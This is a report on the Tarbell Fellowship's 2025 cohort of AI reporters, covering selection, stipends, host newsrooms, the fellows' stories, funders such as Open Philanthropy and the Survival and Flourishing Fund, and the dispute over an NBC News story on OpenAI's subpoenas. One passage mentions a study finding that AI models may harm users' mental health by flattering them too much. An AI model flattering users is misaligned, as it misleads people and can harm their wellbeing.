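# The Tarbell Fellowship's 2025 Cohort: Philanthropic Funding for AI Reporters in Newsrooms

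## How did the 2025 fellowship work, and how did it differ from 2023 and 2024?

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (Tarbell) is a nonprofit that trains journalists to cover artificial intelligence (AI) and pays them while they work at established news outlets. Its main programme, the Tarbell Fellowship, takes about a year. Fellows study AI and reporting for a few months, meet for a summit, and then begin a nine-month placement as reporters at a host newsroom, under that newsroom's editors. Tarbell pays each fellow a stipend during the placement. The 2025 cohort had 16 fellows, more than twice as many as the year before. Outside the fellowship, Tarbell runs Tarbell Grants (money for single stories), residencies for senior writers and its own publication, Transformer.

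The fellowship began as a project of Training for Good, a careers organisation that came out of the nonprofit incubator Charity Entrepreneurship in 2021. In September 2022, Cillian Crosson, who co-founded Training for Good and now runs Tarbell, invited people with up to five years in journalism to apply for the fellowship's first year. His forum post, *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open (one-year journalism programme)* (Cillian_, 2022), sought reporters who wanted to cover important subjects "such as global poverty and existential risks" (threats to humanity's survival), rather than AI in particular. A year later, Tarbell told prospective donors that from 2024 it would support only fellows covering AI.

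The two organisations took longer to separate legally. While Tarbell was still advertising its 2024 placements, it told donors that it operated under the name Training for Good through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lets a project use its tax status and handles its donations. Tarbell Center describes itself as an independent public charity on a later donation page.

In a September fundraiser, Tarbell Center (2025) made its case for paying reporters by arguing that most outlets lack reliable revenue and so pass over expensive investigations. It said that even technology desks that follow AI closely tend to cover new models and funding deals rather than slower-moving subjects such as research findings or Chinese policy. Tarbell put the number of full-time AI reporters at "just a few dozen", without explaining how it reached that figure, and added that reporters often complained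 of having too little time for the stories they wanted to do.

Another reason Tarbell gave in the fundraiser was that it thought many journalists were too sceptical that AI could transform society within 20 years or threaten it on a large scale, partly because they had not studied the evidence. So Tarbell had some expectation about what an expert would conclude when it set out to add expertise to newsrooms.

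### The 2025 round, from application to placement

Applications opened on 6 January 2025 and closed on 28 February. Tarbell posted its call on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and held an online information session on 15 January. Job and scholarship sites reprinted the terms, and most of the surviving detail about selection comes from those reprints.

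Applicants first filled out a form that took about an hour. According to *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship 2025 (stipend of $50,000)* (Ogar, 2025), they sent a CV and one to three writing samples of 500 to 2,000 words, wrote short essays on why they suited the fellowship, and said where they would like to work. They also answered multiple-choice questions about their motivation and "thinking style". Newsroom experience helped, but Tarbell accepted a background in law or research as a substitute and promised to give potential more weight than experience.

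Opportunities for Africans republished the dates of the later stages. Between 12 and 23 March, candidates did a two-to-three-hour work task meant to show how they would cope in a newsroom covering AI, and recorded answers to general and situational questions about journalism. Interviews from 16 to 30 April consisted of one hour with a member of the fellowship team and one to three conversations with newsrooms that might take the candidate. Completing every stage would have taken up to nine hours. The newsrooms met candidates before any training began, so they could presumably turn people down.

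How Tarbell scored applications is less clear. In summer 2024, it advertised for a fellowship manager to start that September, with duties that included "blind-grading writing samples", or grading them without knowing who wrote them (Tarbell, 2024). That manager would have run the 2025 round, so its samples were probably graded blind, though the timetable for applicants does not mention this. Tarbell says on its website that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

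Tarbell appears never to have published the number of applications for 2025. It reported more than 950 for 2023 and, in an early 2026 job advertisement titled *Program Director, Fellowship*, more than 1,600 for the 20 places in the 2026 round. In the 2024 advertisement, Tarbell wrote that the new manager would choose from over 1,000 candidates, which could be a forecast for 2025 or the count from the previous round. If the 2025 figure was between 1,000 and 1,600, Tarbell accepted between 1 and 1.6 percent of applicants.

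The fellowship started in June 2025 with a ten-week remote course on the technical basics of AI, AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions meant to control the technology) and journalism. Fellows listened to guest lectures, did readings and worked on assignments in pairs. Tarbell told applicants to expect 10 to 40 hours of work a week. Fellows then attended a week-long summit in San Francisco with speakers, workshops and networking events. Tarbell paid for their travel and accommodation.

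Placements ran from September 2025 to May 2026. Tarbell named twelve hosts in its call for applications, from TIME and the Los Angeles Times to small specialist newsletters. It warned that some placements might require a move to the United States or Britain, and said it would try to help with visas.

The standard fellowship lasted nine months, but Tarbell was open to funding stays of up to 24 months if there was "mutual interest". This arrangement dates from the start of the programme. *Training for Good* (2023), Good Ventures' notice of a grant to the parent organisation, lists an extension for a current fellow among the grant's purposes. A reporter who stays on this way still depends on Tarbell's money in the second year.

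### $50,000 or $70,000?

In January 2025, Tarbell offered stipends of "up to $50,000" and said the amount would vary slightly with location and personal circumstances. Some listings gave it as a flat $50,000. In September, as the fellows were starting in their newsrooms, Tarbell told donors the stipend was up to $70,000, without explaining the difference.

Tarbell most likely raised its maximum stipend between the call for applications and the placements. Its fundraiser describes the programme in the present tense and lists the $70,000 figure alongside hosts such as Bloomberg and The Guardian, which took fellows from the 2025 cohort. The figure doesn't match the following round either, for which Tarbell advertised $60,000 to $80,000. It is also possible that the stipend didn't change. A stipend of $50,000 over nine months is equivalent to about $66,700 a year, so the $70,000 may be a rounded-up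 annual rate rather than the amount a fellow receives.

Both numbers are maximums, so a typical fellow's pay is unknown without a list of actual payments. The offer covered only the placement, and Tarbell mentioned no pay for the ten weeks of training.

### The rounds of 2023 and 2024

The first cohort had a much less structured year. Its fellows spent two weeks in Oxford in March 2023, then worked remotely. They could use the stipend to report freelance instead of taking a placement. Crosson's call offered mentorship and speakers but no course on AI. Three fellows went to TIME, one went to Coda, and another freelanced for the New Yorker.

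The programme was still broad. Of the four fellows whose next steps Tarbell described to donors, only one, who had found philanthropic funding, planned to cover risks from AI. Another had a job at TIME and expected to cover global development, a third had gone to Semafor to write about nuclear policy and national security, and the fourth was finishing a New Yorker piece on intimate partner violence.

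The 2024 round looks much more like the 2025 one. *Tarbell Fellowship 2024* (Cillian_, 2023) advertised a nine-month placement, a stipend of $35,000 to $50,000, an eight-week course at about ten hours a week, and another fortnight in Oxford. Tarbell planned for five fellows and took seven. They trained in the spring, met in June, and were due in their newsrooms from July 2024 to March 2025. By that summer Tarbell was describing the course as ten weeks long, so the 2025 cohort was not the first to get a ten-week version.

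| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 7, including 5 full-time | 7 | 16 |
| Subject | Neglected topics, AI among them | AI | AI |
| Stipend | Up to $50,000 | $35,000 to $50,000 | Up to $50,000 in the call; up to $70,000 in the September fundraiser |
| Training | Mentorship and a two-week Oxford summit | Remote course of 8 weeks (later 10), about 10 hours a week; two-week Oxford summit | Remote course of 10 weeks, 10 to 40 hours a week; one-week San Francisco summit |
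| Placement | No fixed length in the call | 9 months | 9 months, with extension to 24 months possible |
| Type of host | A news magazine and a smaller outlet; freelance work also allowed | Magazines, technology publications and policy outlets | The same types, plus daily newspapers, a financial news service and a television network |

The biggest change in 2025 was a larger cohort, placed with a wider range of hosts. The course was also potentially much heavier. The 2025 terms allowed for 100 to 400 hours of study, compared with about 80 hours in 2024, when the course was advertised as eight weeks at ten hours a week. The summit was cut in half, but it moved from Oxford to San Francisco, where many of the companies the fellows would cover have their offices.

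The head-counts don't quite agree. The Washington Examiner gives seven fellows for 2024 and 16 for 2025. Adding the seven that Crosson reported for 2023 makes 30, but the Tarbell Center counted 25 placements in September 2025, after the third cohort had started.

Some of the gap comes from the first year. Crosson counted seven fellows chosen from over 950 applications, while Tarbell counted five full-time fellows from the same pool, so the other two were presumably part-time. One of the five freelanced and had no ordinary newsroom placement. Counting only the four who did brings the total down to 27. The remaining difference of two is harder to explain. In a job advertisement from early 2026, Tarbell described growing the programme "from 15" fellows a year, so one member of the 2025 cohort may have dropped out, or the figure may be rounded. The best figure for the number chosen in 2025 is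 still 16.

### What became of earlier fellows

Tarbell's main evidence that the fellowship launches careers is one figure from its September 2025 fundraiser, where it reported that 42% of full-time alumni had moved into journalism roles at leading outlets "so far". The others were freelancing, had accepted Tarbell-funded 12-month extensions, or had left for what Tarbell called impactful roles outside journalism.

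The 42% figure doesn't cover the 2025 cohort, whose placements had only just begun, so it must rest on the first two rounds. There were five full-time fellows in 2023 and seven in 2024, and five out of twelve is 42%. Tarbell didn't publish the calculation, but if it got the figure this way, there were so few fellows that one more hire would have raised it to 50%. On its other donation page, Tarbell dropped the words "full-time" and gave 42% for fellowship alumni in general. That claim is broader than the one in the fundraiser, and it doesn't fit the arithmetic, because no whole number of people out of fourteen comes to 42%.

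Even if accurate, the 42% figure is hard to interpret. Tarbell did not define "leading outlet" and had no comparison group, and people chosen over more than 900 other applicants might well have found good jobs without a fellowship. The figure could also understate how many alumni remained in journalism, because it does not count those on funded extensions as successes, even though they were still reporting at newsrooms.

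While raising money for the 2024 round, Tarbell estimated only a 60% chance that at least one of its five planned fellows would be working at a major newsroom five years later and devoting at least a fifth of their writing to AI.

### What changed after 2025

The standard stipend rose to $60,000 to $80,000 for the 2026 fellowship, according to Tarbell Center's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (2025), so the new minimum was above the maximum advertised to 2025 applicants. The 2026 round, which runs from 8 June 2026 to 31 May 2027 according to Roush's *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (2026), was also the first to welcome mid-career journalists. Applicants with at least five years in journalism or AI could become senior fellows on $90,000 to $110,000. Journo Resources' *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship, Tarbell Center* says senior fellows had to spend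 about five hours a week during the course on mentoring and workshops.

For 2027–28, Tarbell raised the amounts again, to $75,000–$120,000 for early-career fellows and $115,000–$135,000 for senior fellows (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open*). It also raised the experience required for a senior fellowship to seven years.

Selection now takes longer too. In 2025, interviews with Tarbell and with the newsrooms took place in the same two weeks, and the process ended two months after the deadline. For 2027–28, Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page lists separate interview rounds and a final choice in late March, about four months after the November 2026 deadline. Tarbell is also more direct about visas, now telling applicants that sponsorship is uncommon and depends on the host newsroom, and that the fellowship mainly suits people who already have the right to work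 where its partners are based.

The next fellows will have to study full-time during the course, whereas the 2025 fellows could expect as little as ten hours a week. Tarbell Center now advertises three months of training, compared with ten weeks in 2025, but in its timetable the course runs for only nine weeks, from 7 June to 6 August 2027, and the summit follows after a week's gap. The three months evidently include the summit and the time around it.

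## Who were the 2025 fellows, where did they work and what did they report?

Three of the 16 fellows are identifiable from newsroom announcements and author pages: Robert Hart at The Verge, Kai Williams at the newsletter Understanding AI, and Nikita Ostrovsky at TIME. None of these sources gives a cohort year, but the dates fit 2025 better than any other round. Another eight people held Tarbell fellowships at known newsrooms, and some of them were probably in the 2025 cohort too.

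Hart has the clearest start date. On 11 September 2025, the month placements began, *Hart now covering AI for The Verge* (Roush, 2025) reported that The Verge had hired Hart in London with support from a Tarbell "Senior Fellowship". Hart was previously a senior reporter at Forbes, leading breaking news coverage of science, technology and health from its London desk. The fellowship's title is a little odd because Tarbell didn't advertise senior fellowships until the 2026 round. Tarbell may have tested the idea with Hart, in which case Hart might not be one of the 16.

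Understanding AI's *Welcome Kai!* introduced Williams as a mathematics graduate who had spent a year improving as a programmer and studying AI safety at MATS, a research training programme. Williams was to write for the newsletter full-time for nine months.

Tarbell said in its call for applications that its ideal applicants were aspiring journalists "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". Williams's safety research fits that description more obviously than Hart's years in newsrooms. But Understanding AI told readers that schools and universities would probably be a major focus of Williams's reporting, and that it didn't expect existential risk to be one.

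TIME's author page *Nikita Ostrovsky* describes Ostrovsky as an AI reporter currently supported by Tarbell and lists stories up to 18 June 2026. In July 2026, Williams also reported still having Tarbell's support. A fellow from the 2024 round would have finished in March 2025, or in March 2026 with a 12-month extension, so both almost certainly joined in 2025.

### The other names

In its September 2025 fundraiser, the Tarbell Center named six fellows as examples of its placements since the programme began: Aisha Down at The Guardian, Vincent Chow at the South China Morning Post, Nilesh Christopher at the Los Angeles Times, Jakub Kraus at Lawfare, Rocket Drew at The Information and Harry Booth at TIME. It didn't say which year's cohort each fellow belonged to.

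Chow is very likely a 2025 fellow. The Washington Examiner's review of the 2025 cohort's articles included stories that the South China Morning Post's fellow published in October, a month after Tarbell named Chow as the fellow there. Down and Christopher are also likely 2025 fellows, because both worked at daily newspapers, while the known 2024 hosts were magazines, technology publications and policy outlets. This reasoning doesn't show which cohort Kraus and Drew belonged to, since their hosts were the same kinds of outlet as those in 2024.

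Booth was probably in an earlier cohort. TIME mentions Tarbell on Ostrovsky's page but not on Booth's (*Harry Booth*), which describes him only as a reporter in the London bureau and lists stories from October 2025 onwards. But TIME could have hired a 2025 fellow permanently and then removed the Tarbell credit. Two more people have a Tarbell credit but no year. TIME's *Tharin Pillay* describes Pillay as an editorial fellow with current Tarbell support, and a copy of a Verge author page, *Elissa Welle*, gives Welle's title as "Former Tarbell AI Fellow".

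| Fellow | Host | Beat, where known | In the 2025 cohort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Hart | The Verge | AI's social effects, health and science, policy, safety and the leading labs | Yes, but possibly outside the 16 |
| Kai Williams | Understanding AI | AI, with education as an expected focus | Yes |
| Nikita Ostrovsky | TIME | AI companies, international competition, research and jobs | Yes |
| Name unconfirmed | NBC News | AI | Yes |
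| Vincent Chow | South China Morning Post | AI, including Chinese companies | Very likely |
| Aisha Down | The Guardian | AI | Likely |
| Nilesh Christopher | Los Angeles Times | AI | Likely |
| Name unconfirmed | Bloomberg | AI and technology | Likely |
| Name unconfirmed | MIT Technology Review | AI | Likely |
| Jakub Kraus | Lawfare | AI | Unclear |
| Rocket Drew | The Information | AI | Unclear |
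| Tharin Pillay | TIME | How AI and other digital technologies change people | Unclear |
| Harry Booth | TIME | AI companies and policy, among other subjects | Probably earlier |
| Elissa Welle | The Verge | AI products and copyright | Probably earlier |

Even if everyone in the table belonged to the 2025 cohort, two of the 16 places would be unaccounted for.

### Advertised hosts and actual hosts

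Four of the twelve newsrooms that Tarbell advertised in January 2025 took a fellow that year: TIME, The Verge, Understanding AI and the South China Morning Post. The Los Angeles Times very likely did too. A notice that Roush published in January 2026 lists MIT Technology Review among the 2025 hosts, though "hosts in 2025" could also cover the last months of the 2024 placements. Lawfare and The Information had taken fellows by September 2025, in either the 2024 or the 2025 round.

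It is unclear whether any of the remaining newsrooms, Platformer, The Dispatch, Euractiv and ChinaTalk, took a 2025 fellow. Euractiv covers European Union politics from Brussels, one of the cities offered to 2025 applicants. By September 2026, the Tarbell Center no longer had a partner newsroom in Brussels, but Euractiv could have hosted a fellow in 2025 and left the programme afterwards.

Some of the best-known hosts weren't on the January list. The Guardian and Bloomberg were in a version of the advertisement that the job board Jobijoba carried by 22 February, six days before applications closed. Tarbell may have signed them up after the first version, or it may have left them out of that version, which said only that hosts "include" the twelve. NBC News took its fellow in about September, according to the Washington Examiner, a month before announcing major layoffs.

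The news site Semafor took a Tarbell fellow "earlier this year" but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), an article by Semafor's own media editor. Tani gave no reason. If this happened in the autumn, the fellow was probably in the 2025 cohort, and the departure could explain why Tarbell later described the programme as having 15 fellows a year rather than 16. If it happened in the first few months of 2025, the fellow would have come from the previous round.

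Fellows who stayed seem to have had fairly ordinary jobs. Tani reported that The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and The Information largely treated them like junior employees. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company told Tani that fellows worked under the outlets' editors.

### What they reported

TIME lists 15 stories by Ostrovsky between late December 2025 and June 2026. Their subjects vary, but most are about AI companies or the uses of their products. In April, Ostrovsky wrote about why technology companies had begun to keep their most capable models from the public. In May, after Elon Musk lost a lawsuit against OpenAI, Ostrovsky wrote that the trial had exposed the struggles of Musk's AI company, xAI.

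Other stories were about competition between countries. In January, Ostrovsky used six charts to compare the United States and China on measures such as computing power, talent, energy and revenue. In June, Ostrovsky wrote about Russia's attempt to become self-sufficient in AI. One of Vladimir Putin's daughters was helping to lead a drive for AI talent, but Ostrovsky identified chip supply as a serious obstacle.

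On 7 April, Ostrovsky also covered a quantum computing advance that AI had helped to produce, and new research suggesting that machines able to break internet encryption could arrive sooner than expected. A week later, Ostrovsky wrote a favourable story about a new AI tool for diagnosing genetic diseases. The tool's own researchers said it could find the mutations that cause disease and explain them in biological terms.

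In May, Ostrovsky reported on small businesses that were already replacing workers with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents' work ranged from sales to onboarding new staff. Another story, which had little to do with AI, examined how Venezuela had come to depend on Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service, during a political crisis.

Ostrovsky's stories on quantum computing and the US–China race were a good fit for Tarbell's wish for more reporting on research and China. But Ostrovsky also did ordinary technology reporting, including a piece on the self-driving company Wayve's plans to challenge its larger rival Waymo. Two other stories covered documents that AI companies had just published about how their models should behave: Anthropic's constitution for Claude in January and OpenAI's explanation of its Model Spec in March.

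The South China Morning Post's fellow, probably Chow, published two stories with nearly opposite messages days apart in October 2025. According to the Washington Examiner, the first covered a Chinese technology firm that said AI had made its research more efficient. The second covered a study that found AI models might harm people's mental health by flattering them too much. The efficiency gain was the company's own figure, so, at least from the Examiner's description, the critical story had somewhat better evidence.

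The fellow at NBC News reported on OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. That story became the most disputed of the round. Tani credited fellows over the years with "legitimately newsworthy scoops", some positive about AI and others critical of OpenAI or Anthropic, but gave no other examples.

Tarbell's own selection of stories is less useful for judging the 2025 cohort because it doesn't separate the fellowship from Tarbell Grants. The organisation's donation page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists 12 stories that Tarbell was proud to have supported. At least three came from the grants programme: a Le Monde article on testing the safety of AI models, an MIT Technology Review project on AI's energy use, and an investigation into the defence company Anduril's ambitions in Britain.

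Several other stories ran at newsrooms that also hosted fellows, so they could have come from either programme. They include The Information's report on state attorneys general reprimanding OpenAI over child safety, and a Guardian article about a leading AI scientist who left the United States for China. Most of the fellowship stories on Tarbell's list are probably by earlier fellows, because Tarbell wrote it in 2025, when that year's fellows had spent at most a few months in their newsrooms.

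### A source's view of the reporters

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote in a comment on the Tarbell Center fundraiser that several of Tarbell's journalists had interviewed him for articles. He said they were often less experienced than their colleagues, but had read the paper they were asking about, prepared their questions well, and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist he had dealt with. He added that calling them "better" did not mean they agreed with him, and that their questions were often critical and pressed him on the limits of the work.

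This is useful evidence because the subject of an article on technical research is well placed to spot mistakes in it. But it is one person's impression, with no examples or error counts. Hobbhahn also works in a field that Tarbell's funders support, and recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell in the same comment. The comment dates from about autumn 2025, so most of these interviews were probably with fellows from earlier rounds.

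Marcus Abramovitch, another donor on the same page, had heard good things about the reporters from a couple of people. But Abramovitch worried that Tarbell was trying to grow extremely quickly and had not been very cost-effective, though Abramovitch admitted not having done many calculations.

### After May 2026

The standard placements ended in May 2026, but at least two fellows seem to have stayed where they were. After 18 June, TIME was still crediting Tarbell for supporting Ostrovsky. In July, *Kai Williams*, a short biography on Williams's personal newsletter, still described a Tarbell-supported job at Understanding AI. Both fellows may have received the extension that Tarbell offered, or their biographies may have been out of date.

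A third possible case is Effie Webb, a reporter at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in Britain. The Tarbell Center lists the bureau as a past host but doesn't give a year. In autumn 2026, Webb joined a ten-month Pulitzer Center fellowship worth up to $25,000 to investigate AI's effects on communities, according to the center's announcement, *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*. The announcement doesn't mention Tarbell, so Webb's place in the 2025 cohort is unconfirmed. If Webb was a Tarbell fellow, Webb moved to a funder with quite different worries about AI. The Pulitzer Center accused large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and said it wanted reporting on the harm AI was already doing.

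## Who paid for the 2025 cohort, and how much?

Most of the money probably came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. No funder seems to have announced a grant for the 2025 cohort alone. The large grants went either to the fellowship over several years or to Tarbell as a whole, so their dates and stated purposes are the best guide to which of them could have paid for these 16 fellows.

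### The grants

In September 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a $575,000 grant to Training for Good, then Tarbell's parent organisation. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, now lists the amount as $999,000 and dates the change to February 2025. Applications for the 2025 round closed that month, so the extra $424,000 could have been new money for the cohort, but it could also have been an older top-up posted late to the website. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, not under journalism.

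Open Philanthropy then gave $816,000 in general support in November 2024, two months before applications opened, and $2,888,000 for operating costs in August 2025, a month before placements began. Both figures come from an aggregator of grant announcements rather than the funder's own pages.

The other large donor was Jaan Tallinn, an investor who pays for grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $520,000 for "General support of Tarbell Fellowship". The grant may also have paid for residencies and Tarbell Grants. An older donation page from the Tarbell Center shows that it was already running both when it advertised its 2024 placements. The grant's description doesn't rule this out, because SFF used the same wording for most projects that received their grants through another charity, as Tarbell did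 through its fiscal sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund.

A year later, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) listed $783,000 in general support for Tarbell. Of this, $583,000 was an ordinary grant and $200,000 a matching pledge, under which Tallinn would add a dollar for every dollar Tarbell raised elsewhere by 30 June 2026. SFF scored applicants higher if they agreed to take some of their money as a matching pledge. SFF also calculated what the preferences of the round's twelve evaluators, averaged together, would fund. That average accounted for $402,000 of Tarbell's total, more than any of the three panels did, which suggests fairly wide support among the evaluators.

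It is unclear how much of the match Tarbell earned. Its fundraiser on the donation site Every.org, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, shows $42,428 raised towards a goal of $400,000, and a second on the funding site Manifund raised $28,650. The total of about $71,000 is well short of the $200,000 needed for the full match, but Tarbell may have received other donations that counted.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Stated purpose |
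|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | Unclear |
| September 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $999,000, first listed at $575,000 | The fellowship, Training for Good's general costs and one fellow's extension |
| 2024 | Tallinn, through SFF | $520,000 | General support of Tarbell Fellowship |
| November 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $816,000 | General support |
| 2024, notice published February 2025 | Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | Tarbell Grants |
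| August 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $2,888,000 | Operating costs |
| 2025 | Tallinn, through SFF | $583,000 | General support |
| 2025, open until June 2026 | Tallinn, through SFF | Up to $200,000 | Match for outside donations |

The EA Infrastructure Fund pays for projects that support the effective altruism movement. The amount of its grant comes from the *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* page on Trace, Manifund's database of AI safety grants, and the date comes from a civic technology directory's entry of the same name. Tarbell had probably spent most of this money on the first two cohorts before the third started.

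The directory also names smaller donors, but not how much they gave. The Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation gave in 2023 and 2024. ACX Grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Hazel Browne gave in 2024, and the Casey & Family Foundation, the Newman Family Charitable Fund and Cullen O'Keefe gave in 2025. Tarbell refuses anonymous donations above $10,000.

The grants in the table add up to about $6.5 million, excluding the matching pledge and the gifts of unknown size. Open Philanthropy gave 72% of that. Another funder, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It has also received money from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner.

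### Whose money paid which fellow?

General support goes into the whole organisation's budget, so it can also pay for staff and Tarbell's other programmes. According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder, so some of the Coefficient money must have gone to Transformer's journalists.

Suppose Tarbell spent Open Philanthropy's $816,000 and Tallinn's $520,000 in the same year. An accountant could assign a TIME fellow's stipend to either grant without changing the fellow's pay or the rest of Tarbell's spending. It would therefore be wrong to say that a particular donor paid for a particular fellow, unless the donor had earmarked the money. The records show only that general donors helped fund the organisation that paid the fellow.

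The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did earmark its $150,000. Its *Tarbell* (2025) describes the money as support for Tarbell Grants, to help established journalists report on "current & future harms from AI", with possible topics including the inner workings of AI companies and their lobbying. If Tarbell followed those terms, none of the money went towards any fellow's stipend, including that of the NBC News fellow whose story led OpenAI to complain about FLI's funding.

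The gift could still have helped the fellowship indirectly. Tarbell planned to hand out $350,000 through Tarbell Grants in 2025, and FLI's money would have covered about 43% of that. If Tarbell would otherwise have paid for a grants programme of the same size from general funds, the gift freed as much as $150,000 for other uses, such as stipends. Tarbell hasn't said whether it would have done that or run a smaller programme, in which case the gift freed nothing.

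### What the stipends cost

Sixteen stipends at the advertised maximum of $50,000 come to $800,000. At the $70,000 maximum given in Tarbell's September fundraiser, they come to $1.12 million. If the $70,000 was an annual rate, each fellow would have received at most $52,500 for nine months, for a total of $840,000. The true total may be lower than all three figures, because some fellows may have received less than the maximum.

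The August 2025 grant could have paid for every stipend at least twice over. Even if Open Philanthropy meant it to last two years, half of it, $1.44 million, would have exceeded the highest estimate of the stipends' total. But Tarbell was due to finish interviewing in April, so it probably chose the fellows before it had this grant. It may have been relying on the $1.34 million from Open Philanthropy's and SFF's 2024 grants, or have known that more money was coming.

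Besides the stipends, Tarbell had to pay for the course, the summit and the staff who selected and supported the fellows. It hasn't published a separate budget for any of these. Extending a fellowship by 12 months at the same monthly rate as the stipend would cost between about $67,000 and $93,000. Two fellows seem to have stayed on, and if both did so for a year, Tarbell would have needed up to $187,000 more.

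Tarbell seems to have paid the fellows without help from the newsrooms. It promised all fellows "fully-funded placements" in its call for applications, *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*. The Washington Examiner reported that Tarbell pays their salaries, citing the fellow at NBC News as an example. Critics told Tani that newsrooms were in effect accepting "free labor", which also suggests that the hosts paid little or nothing.

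This doesn't rule out a newsroom topping up a stipend, especially in an expensive city or for a more experienced reporter such as Hart at The Verge, though no host seems to have announced doing so. The hosts did provide editors, and supervising even a fully funded fellow took time those editors could have used for other work.

### The $26 million total

By November 2026, Trace listed $25,993,457 in grants to Tarbell, of which $23,100,930, or 89%, came from Coefficient Giving. This total is not the budget for the 2025 fellowship. Coefficient's three grants in the table come to $4.7 million, so Tarbell received at least $18.4 million in other grants.

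The dates of those other grants are unclear, but most of the money probably arrived after September 2025. Tarbell was asking donors for another $6.4 million at the time, which would have been odd for an organisation of its size if it already had $18 million. A grant late in 2025 could have paid for some of the cohort's later months. Money arriving after May 2026 could have paid for extensions but not for the standard placements.

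Tallinn's latest grant to Tarbell was $807,000 in general support, listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s 2026 round, which Trace dates to September, four months after the placements ended. Moskovitz also funded many of the organisations in that round, but SFF names only Tallinn as the source of Tarbell's grant.

Trace's total isn't exact. It includes the full $200,000 matching pledge, whether or not Tarbell earned it, but nothing from the seven smaller donors listed in the civic technology directory. It still counts the $28,650 that Tarbell raised on Manifund and returned in September 2026 because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, a former executive convicted over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The amount from Coefficient may be too low because, according to Manifund (2026), the funder's public database leaves out some of its AI grants.

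Tarbell has come to depend more on one funder. Coefficient provided about 72% of the grants in the table and 89% of the larger total. If Coefficient withdrew, Tallinn's $807,000 would pay for about ten fellows at $80,000 each, leaving almost nothing for staff or training.

### Was it good value?

Tarbell argued that the extra $6.4 million would let it expand all its programs at once in 2026. It wanted to go from 16 fellows to 20, including five senior ones, and to place some of them at papers such as the Washington Post and the Financial Times. It also planned to double Tarbell Grants from $400,000 to $800,000 a year, give another $500,000 directly to newsrooms and new outlets, expand its residencies, and increase Transformer's subscribers from 6,000 to more than 40,000.

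The fellowship would have used only part of the $6.4 million. At the highest stipends later advertised for 2026, 15 ordinary fellows and five senior fellows would cost $1.75 million. Adding both kinds of grants brings the total to $3.05 million, which leaves more than half of the money for staff, training, residencies and Transformer.

Abramovitch gave $7,500 despite doubts about Tarbell's cost-effectiveness and rapid growth. There was some reason to worry about the growth, since Tarbell's goal rose from supporting 1,000 good stories about AI by 2029, on its older donation page, to 10,000 by 2030 in its September 2025 fundraiser. Abramovitch also disliked matching campaigns and the effort to raise money from sources other than Open Philanthropy, and called both "a sort of tragedy of the commons". SFF takes nearly the opposite view, and created its matching pledges partly to make organisations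 less reliant on a few donors. Tarbell's record suggests that such reliance is a real problem.

In a November 2025 review that Trace reproduces, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted that there was already plenty of technology reporting, with more every day, and was unsure "if people trying to do this even need fellowships". Mowshowitz still thought that a small amount of money per person could help people get started, and was happy for Tarbell to receive much more. Mowshowitz had also been an evaluator in SFF's 2025 round, on a panel that accounted for only $47,000 of Tarbell's $783,000.

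The need for the funding probably varied between newsrooms. NBC News was about to lay off staff, so it might well not have created its fellow's job with its own money. Without Tarbell, Hart would presumably have kept covering technology at Forbes.

A rough cost per story can be estimated for one fellow, Ostrovsky, whose 15 stories for TIME cover about six months. At the maximum rates, the stipend for that period would have been $33,000 to $47,000, or about $2,200 to $3,100 a story before training and staff costs. That is towards the lower end of the $1,000 to $15,000 that Tarbell Grants pays for a reporting project, but grants often pay for longer investigations, so the fellowship isn't necessarily better value.

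## Did the funding influence the coverage?

The argument over Tarbell's funding began with a story by the fellow at NBC News, who reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had served subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Tani, who revealed in Semafor on 7 December that OpenAI had complained about the story, dates it to both "last month" and October. October is almost certainly right, because Futurism, a technology news site, gives the same month in its summary of NBC's findings.

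OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. One went to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the nonprofit Encode, who said a sheriff had delivered it to his home. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin said OpenAI wanted to see messages to California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a state AI transparency law that Encode had helped draft. Calvin thought the lawsuit was a pretext for intimidating critics. According to Krietzberg's (2025) article for the news site Puck, *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, played the subpoenas down as routine fact-finding.

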